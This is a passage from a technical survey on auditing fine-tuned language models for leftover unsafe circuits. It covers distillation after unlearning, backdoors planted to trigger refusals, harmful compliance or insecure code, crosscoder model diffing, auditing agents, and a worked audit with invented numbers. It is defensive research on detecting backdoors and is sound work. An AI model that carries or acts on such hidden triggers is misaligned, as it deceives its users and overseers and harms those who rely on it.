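No oracle exists in practice, so Lee and colleagues next used teachers trained with one of three standard unlearning methods. Distilling these teachers into randomly initialized models made the capability harder to restore in every case. Distillation helped least on arithmetic with a teacher that had unlearned poorly. That teacher still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right, compared with 1.3% for the best teacher.

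Training from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the teacher's weights and using the result as the student's starting point:

starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0, the student started as an exact copy. Raising α made relearning slower but required more training to recover the wanted skills. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on filtered data did, using 60 to 80% of the computation. Its advantage was less clear on hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where it also slowed relearning but general knowledge scores fell by almost 5%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods.

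The teacher's quality also matters. *DUET* (2026), which proposes a different way of combining unlearning and distillation, trained students to copy a teacher that unlearning had badly damaged. The students lost general knowledge and still did not unlearn effectively.

The unlearning results are consistent with subliminal learning, because in both cases a student inherits more when it starts from the teacher's weights or from the same base model. But random initialisation protects only against capabilities or traits that no longer appear in the teacher's outputs. After successful unlearning, those outputs contain few examples of the capability, but if a trait is still active in the teacher, it may affect every probability the teacher assigns. An auditor therefore needs to know both how the developer initialised the student and whether the teacher still had the unsafe trait when it produced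 the training data.

### Following an unsafe circuit into the student

None of these studies traced an unsafe circuit from teacher to student. The two DistilGPT-2 studies traced circuits for harmless tasks. Lee and colleagues inferred what remained from the speed of relearning, and Dubiński and colleagues measured only behaviour. Morgulis and Hewitt came closest because some of their steering vectors promoted harmful or false statements, such as "AI is superior to humans". But they tracked a direction they had inserted themselves, and the students still gave those statements a low probability.

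The French backdoor would be a good first test. Prompts with female and male names already form clean and corrupted pairs, and because the models share a base, every head in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. A researcher could find the circuit in the teacher, then insert the student's versions of those heads into the teacher and calculate the recovery ratio. Students trained on numbers from the original model would be the control. The main difficulty would be the weak effect in the student, which ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three training runs.

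## Checking a fine-tuned model for unsafe circuits it still carries

A fine-tuned model can stop showing an unsafe behaviour and still carry the circuit that produced it. "Still carry" can mean several things, which need different evidence:

| Finding | What it means | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The weights contain parts that can still do the circuit's job | The parts work when an auditor copies them into a model that shows the behaviour |
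| Activatable | Something can switch the behaviour back on | A trigger, an inserted activation or a little training restores it more easily than in a model that never had it |
| Active | The circuit affects answers to ordinary inputs | Disabling it changes those answers |

Every active circuit is activatable, and every activatable circuit is present, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a backdoor whose trigger never comes up in normal use is present and activatable but not active. Testing for a leftover backdoor requires a comparison with a model that never had the behaviour, because enough training can put a backdoor into almost any model.

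### How fine-tuning changes circuits

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying abilities. The model usually learned a thin "wrapper" on top of them, which made an ability seem to have changed. When the researchers trained the model further on a task that needed the wrapped ability, the ability returned within a few training steps. In the table's terms, it was present and activatable. The researchers warned that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose.

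*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the instruct model itself and found that the relatives scored 4.9 points lower on safety tests on average. One of the eight is the base model, which never had instruction tuning. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. A group of Qwen models showed no average loss. Adding a safety direction extracted from the instruct model raised the Llama scores by about 8.5 points, so the fine-tuned models evidently still responded to it.

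The wrapper account does not specify what happens to the circuit itself. Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened an existing entity-tracking circuit and added heads to it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, suspected that such results came from choosing tasks the base model could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of math problems that it initially did poorly on, and used EAP-IG to extract a circuit at successive checkpoints. Most nodes persisted, but the edges changed two to three times as much. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers.

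Part of that ratio comes from how the measure is defined. A node leaves a circuit only when all its edges do, so edges will nearly always change more. The measure also adds up the changes between successive checkpoints, so an edge near the cut-off can drop out, return and be counted twice. The result is still a good reason not to assume that the connections between heads are stable just because the list of heads is.

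Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked how circuits changed as Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were fine-tuned, by summing the absolute change in every edge's causal effect. Circuits changed substantially, even for tasks the model performed with 100% accuracy before fine-tuning, and the attention parts changed much more than the MLP parts. Some of this difference between attention and MLP may be noise, because attention circuits from two samples of the same data also agreed less with each other than MLP circuits did.

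In other results, the share of a circuit that survives fine-tuning varies widely. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), a study of "us versus them" bias, compared the 300 strongest edges before and after fine-tuning. It reports that training on Shakespeare preserved 88 to 92% of these edges in GPT-2 small but only 2% in Llama-2's circuit for statements about the ingroup. With a different training set, Llama-3's ingroup circuit kept 0% of its edges, while its circuit for ingroup and outgroup statements combined kept 84%. An auditor who had tested only ingroup prompts would have reported that the whole circuit was gone.

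At the other extreme, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) followed a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model through a switch in training data from one web corpus to another. The same five induction heads did the same job throughout. This is an easy case, since the new text needed induction as much as the old. The study also identified heads by what they do, whereas the studies that found large changes ranked edges by their effect. A head can keep its function while its influence on other components changes. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) likewise found that a Llama model tuned for security work classifies scripts through a layer-12 attention route inherited from its base model.

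### Locating a backdoor with learned masks

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) put three backdoors into both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then looked for the parts of each model responsible for them. One made the model refuse every request that began with a certain phrase. Another made it comply with harmful requests that contained a short string, and the third made it misclassify news articles rewritten as poetry.

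Their method gives every neuron an adjustable number, z, that determines whether the neuron is on or off. It applies the sigmoid function to z and rounds the result to 0 (off) or 1 (on). With z = 0.2, the sigmoid gives 0.55 and the neuron stays on. If training lowers z to −0.1, the sigmoid gives 0.475 and the neuron turns off. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the method uses a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding step when calculating how to adjust z.

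The researchers trained two sets of switches together on 100 examples:

- The clean set had to leave a model that answers normally, with or without the trigger.
- The backdoor set had to leave a small circuit that gives the backdoor response when the trigger is there and does not behave like the normal model when it isn't.

Penalties kept the clean model large, the backdoor circuit small and the overlap between them low. The table shows the results after the researchers switched off the units outside the clean set. The attack rate is the share of triggered prompts that produced the backdoor response, and the last column gives accuracy on school mathematics problems.

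| Model and backdoor | Units removed | Attack rate, same dataset | Attack rate, new dataset | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100.0% to 0.0% | 100.0% to 0.4% | 72.5% to 72.0% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 90.6% to 5.5% | 96.1% to 5.5% | 72.6% to 70.9% |
| Llama, misclassification | 0.14% | 100.0% to 15.2% | 100.0% to 30.1% | 73.8% to 73.3% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% to 1.2% | 99.6% to 5.5% | 80.3% to 86.3% |
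| Qwen, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 85.6% to 6.3% | 89.5% to 6.3% | 86.1% to 82.8% |
| Qwen, misclassification | 0.08% | 100.0% to 10.9% | 100.0% to 6.6% | 88.9% to 86.5% |

A low attack rate means little without the last column, because a method can lower the rate by breaking the model. This happened when Yu and colleagues left out the straight-through estimator. Llama's attack rate also fell to zero, but so did its mathematics score.

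Removing 0.42% of the units in Llama stopped the refusal backdoor, but the circuit that could produce the refusals alone was larger, at about 1.7%. Yu and colleagues report that this circuit and the clean model shared 1.70% of all units. These figures imply that nearly the whole circuit was still in the clean model, and that the units whose removal stopped the backdoor were mostly outside the circuit. The Qwen figures (about 6.8% and 6.75%) imply the same. So a model can lose a backdoor behaviour and keep nearly all of a circuit that is sufficient for it when everything else is off. Yu and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities, but the overlap can't be larger than the circuit itself.

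The researchers also retrained the backdoor circuit on clean data while freezing the other 98.0% of Llama's parameters. The refusal attack rate fell from 100% to 0.0% on both datasets. Mathematics accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 72.5% for the original model and 68.8% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Tuning only the circuit worked about as well as LoRA with far fewer adjustable parameters, but it reduced general ability more than cutting units out did. Nobody tested how quickly the backdoor would return with further training, so the result is better evidence that the backdoor was suppressed than that it was removed.

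SafeSeek's main limitation for an auditor is that it can only dissect a backdoor that is already known. Both sets of switches require triggered prompts, and the backdoor set also requires the response those prompts produce.

### Looking for new features with crosscoders

Model diffing starts from the differences between two models instead of a known behaviour. Its best-known tool is the crosscoder, a single dictionary of features trained on the activations of both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B this way. Leaving out a constant for each model, the crosscoder approximates their activations as

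base activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + fₙbₙ

chat activation ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

Here f is how strongly each feature is active on the text, and it is the same for both models. The vectors b and c are the feature's directions in the base and chat models. If b has shrunk to zero while c is long, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. An auditor would examine such features for behaviour that fine-tuning added.

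Many of these "chat-only" features represent concepts that the base model also has. The original crosscoder keeps features sparse with a penalty of f × (length of b + length of c), which causes two errors. If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can push b to zero even though the concept is present in that model. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. With directions of length 1, the penalty is f × (1 + 1) = 2f for a shared feature and f + f = 2f for the split pair, so it does not favor the correct description.

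Minder and colleagues detect both errors by measuring how much of a supposedly chat-only feature best explains each model's activations. If the best amounts were 1.0 for the chat model and 0.9 for the base model (invented numbers), the ratio of 0.9 would show that the feature is in both. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this check. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, largely fixed the problem, because BatchTopK does not penalise length and because splitting a concept in two would waste some of the limited places.

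The better crosscoder found features that affect behaviour. The researchers added chat features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. The half of the selected features that looked most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap in output over the first nine tokens measured, and the other half closed 6%. But over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part it captured, so an unsafe change could be in the part it missed. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now activates on different text.

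Changes from narrow fine-tuning, the kind that might add a backdoor, are even harder to detect. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), standard crosscoders use their limited dictionary entries for features that the models share and miss small changes. The paper adds a term to the training objective for the difference between the two models' activations, and prevents shared features from explaining that difference. It also uses pairs of contrasting texts to make the change easier to detect. The choice of text matters for any crosscoder, because a dictionary trained on text without a trigger will not include features that only the trigger activates.

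Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended the method to unrelated models in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Their version reserves some features for each model that the other cannot use. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Each feature strongly affected its own model's answers but hardly affected the other's.

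The design makes every feature in the reserved set exclusive to one model, so a feature's place there is not evidence that the other model lacks it. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore translated each feature into the other model with a separately trained linear map and checked whether it had the same effect. They say that most features labelled exclusive do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend using the method for screening and then running other tests. The Communist Party feature appeared in every training run, but the American one was missing from some. The method also performed poorly in early tests on pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the pairs an auditor would most often want to compare.

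### Auditing agents

An auditor can also examine a model's training data and behaviour without looking at its internals. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used a language model as the auditor. It had tools to read the fine-tuning data, query the audited model before and after fine-tuning, and run a benchmark of harmful requests. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

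The researchers tested it on eight models with harmful fine-tuning, including backdoors and behaviour hidden behind a cipher, and five with benign fine-tuning. They ran 20 audits per model with each set of tools. The table shows the share of harmful-model audits that flagged the model, at two false alarm rates.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models | 0% | 1.4% |
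| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Reading the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Questioning, data and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| The same, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The 56.2% detection rate is fragile because it depends on allowing one false alarm. The five benign models were audited 20 times each, so a 1% false-alarm rate is one audit in 100. With no false alarms allowed, detection with the full set of tools was only 6.2%. The evidence that training data helps is firmer. Several of the harmful models looked fairly safe on standard prompts and showed the problem only when prompts contained the right trigger or cipher, which the agent could often work out from the data.

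If an agent finds a working trigger, it has shown that the behaviour can be activated, which circuit overlap cannot show. If it finds none, the model may still contain the circuit. Circuit discovery needs a pair of prompts, one with the trigger and one without, and the agent's suspected trigger can be used to write them.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer has a model that writes code with a security hole whenever the request contains a certain phrase. Safety training seems to have stopped this behavior. The numbers in this example are invented.

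The audit needs three models with the same base: the *backdoored* model, the *repaired* model (the backdoored one after safety training), and a *control*. To make the control, the developer fine-tunes the base model on the same coding data without the triggered examples, then gives it the same safety training. Heads and MLP blocks can be matched across the three models by name.

1. **Fix the settings.** The auditor writes 400 coding requests in two versions, one with the trigger and one with a harmless phrase of the same length, and sets half aside for testing. The score is how much more probable a model makes an insecure answer than a safe one, in average log-probability per token. The auditor also sets a margin of 0.2 on the recovery ratio, to use with the three-way decision rule for comparing circuits.
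2. **Test behaviour.** With the trigger, the backdoored model writes insecure code 97% of the time, the repaired model 1% and the control 0%.
3. **Find the reference circuit.** Repeated extraction from the backdoored model finds 17 stable components. Giving them the control's weights lowers the attack rate only from 97% to 30%, so something is missing. A second search with those 17 disabled finds six more heads. Replacing all 23 lowers the rate to 2%.
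4. **Test whether it is present.** The auditor copies the repaired model's weights for the 23 components into the backdoored model. The score on triggered prompts is 2.0 for the unchanged backdoored model, −1.0 with the control's weights and 1.4 with the repaired model's. Recovery is (1.4 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.8. This is the ratio used earlier for emergent misalignment heads, with weights in place of activations, so the result does not depend on what happens upstream in the repaired model.
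5. **Test whether it is activatable.** The auditor takes the outputs of the circuit's earliest components from a triggered run of the backdoored model and inserts them into an untriggered run of the repaired model. If the later components still respond, insecure code returns. Separately, copies of the repaired model and the control get the same short training on triggered examples, and the auditor counts the steps until the attack rate reaches 50%.
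6. **Test whether it is active.** On ordinary requests, the auditor swaps the control's weights into the repaired model's 23 components. If the share of flawed code goes from 4.1% to 4.0%, there is no sign that the circuit affects normal use.

The behavioural test comes out the same in all three of these possible results:

| Test | Control | Retention | Removal | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
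| Attack rate with the trigger | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Recovery from copied weights (95% interval) | 0 by definition | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.88) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) | 0.24 (0.02 to 0.47) |
| Insecure answers after inserting early activations | 3% | 68% | 4% | 15% |
| Training steps to a 50% attack rate (range of five runs) | 300 (260 to 340) | 20 (15 to 30) | 290 (250 to 330) | 150 (40 to 310) |

In the retention case, the parts still work and the backdoor returns fifteen times faster than the control can learn it. In the removal case, the repaired model is hard to tell from one that never had the backdoor. This is evidence that this backdoor, with this trigger, was removed, but not that any others were. In the last case, the recovery interval includes the margin and the training runs give conflicting results, so the auditor needs more prompts and more runs to draw a conclusion.

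The tests can also conflict. If recovery were 0.05 but the model relearned the unsafe behavior in 20 steps, the 23 components would no longer produce that behavior, but something else in the repaired model would make it easy to restore. The cautious conclusion would then be that the model still carries an unsafe circuit in an unknown place.

### False assurances

A circuit can seem gone even though backup components, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, can still do its job. Chen and colleagues compare such redundant parts to an OR gate, where any one input is enough, and warn that simply intersecting two circuits gives a biased picture of what they share. In the worked audit, stopping after the first 17 components would have missed six heads that could produce the behaviour alone or nearly alone. Searching again with the known circuit disabled is slow but is the most direct check.

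Safety training may also have moved the circuit to other heads. Copying weights would then give a score close to zero, because it tests whether the original components still perform their original function. Chen and colleagues saw large shifts in attention, so this is a real possibility. The relearning test helps because it doesn't depend on where the circuit is. If the backdoor returns quickly, the auditor can extract a circuit from the retrained copy and look for its components in the repaired model, although retraining may have created some of them.

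Any test that runs on prompts can miss an unsafe circuit if the prompts leave out a trigger that activates it. If safety training taught the model to ignore one phrase, a paraphrase might still set off the unsafe behavior, and an auditor who tested only the exact phrase would see an attack rate of 1%. Comparing weights avoids this problem, but the method that detected a backdoor without its trigger works only on bilinear networks. For an ordinary transformer, the training data is the best place to look for other triggers.

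The reference circuit may have been incomplete from the start. Extraction methods often disagree about the same task, so a reference built with one method may lack parts that another would have found. For example, Yu and colleagues used their switches on one news dataset to pick out units for a misclassification backdoor in Llama. After they removed those units, the backdoor still worked on 15.2% of triggered articles from that dataset and 30.1% from another. It is safer to build the reference from several methods and datasets, and to accept it only if disabling it stops the behaviour on prompts not used in the search.

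### False alarms

A fine-tuned model can also contain every component of an unsafe circuit because harmless tasks use the same components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested how specific circuits are to their tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of six tasks, it compared the damage from disabling the task's own circuit with the damage from disabling the other tasks' circuits. With EAP-IG circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, disabling the task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text whatever the task.

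If an auditor finds that a "malware circuit" overlaps heavily with a repaired model's circuit for ordinary coding, much of the overlap may be general machinery. Disabling those components would stop the malware but would probably damage harmless tasks too. The control in the worked audit keeps general machinery from inflating the recovery ratio. Its general-purpose parts work as well as the repaired model's, so they raise both scores in the numerator and cancel out. Without a control, the auditor can at least disable the circuit and measure performance on harmless tasks, or disable a harmless task's circuit and see whether the unsafe behaviour falls just as much.

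Using single neurons as nodes makes circuits much more specific to their task. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit did 29.4 points more damage than ablating other tasks' neuron circuits. But neuron circuits are less consistent across prompts. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's single-prompt circuits made up only 3.9% of a typical one, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. An auditor could use heads and MLP blocks to find where to look, then test the neurons inside them on many prompts before reporting that an unsafe circuit survived.
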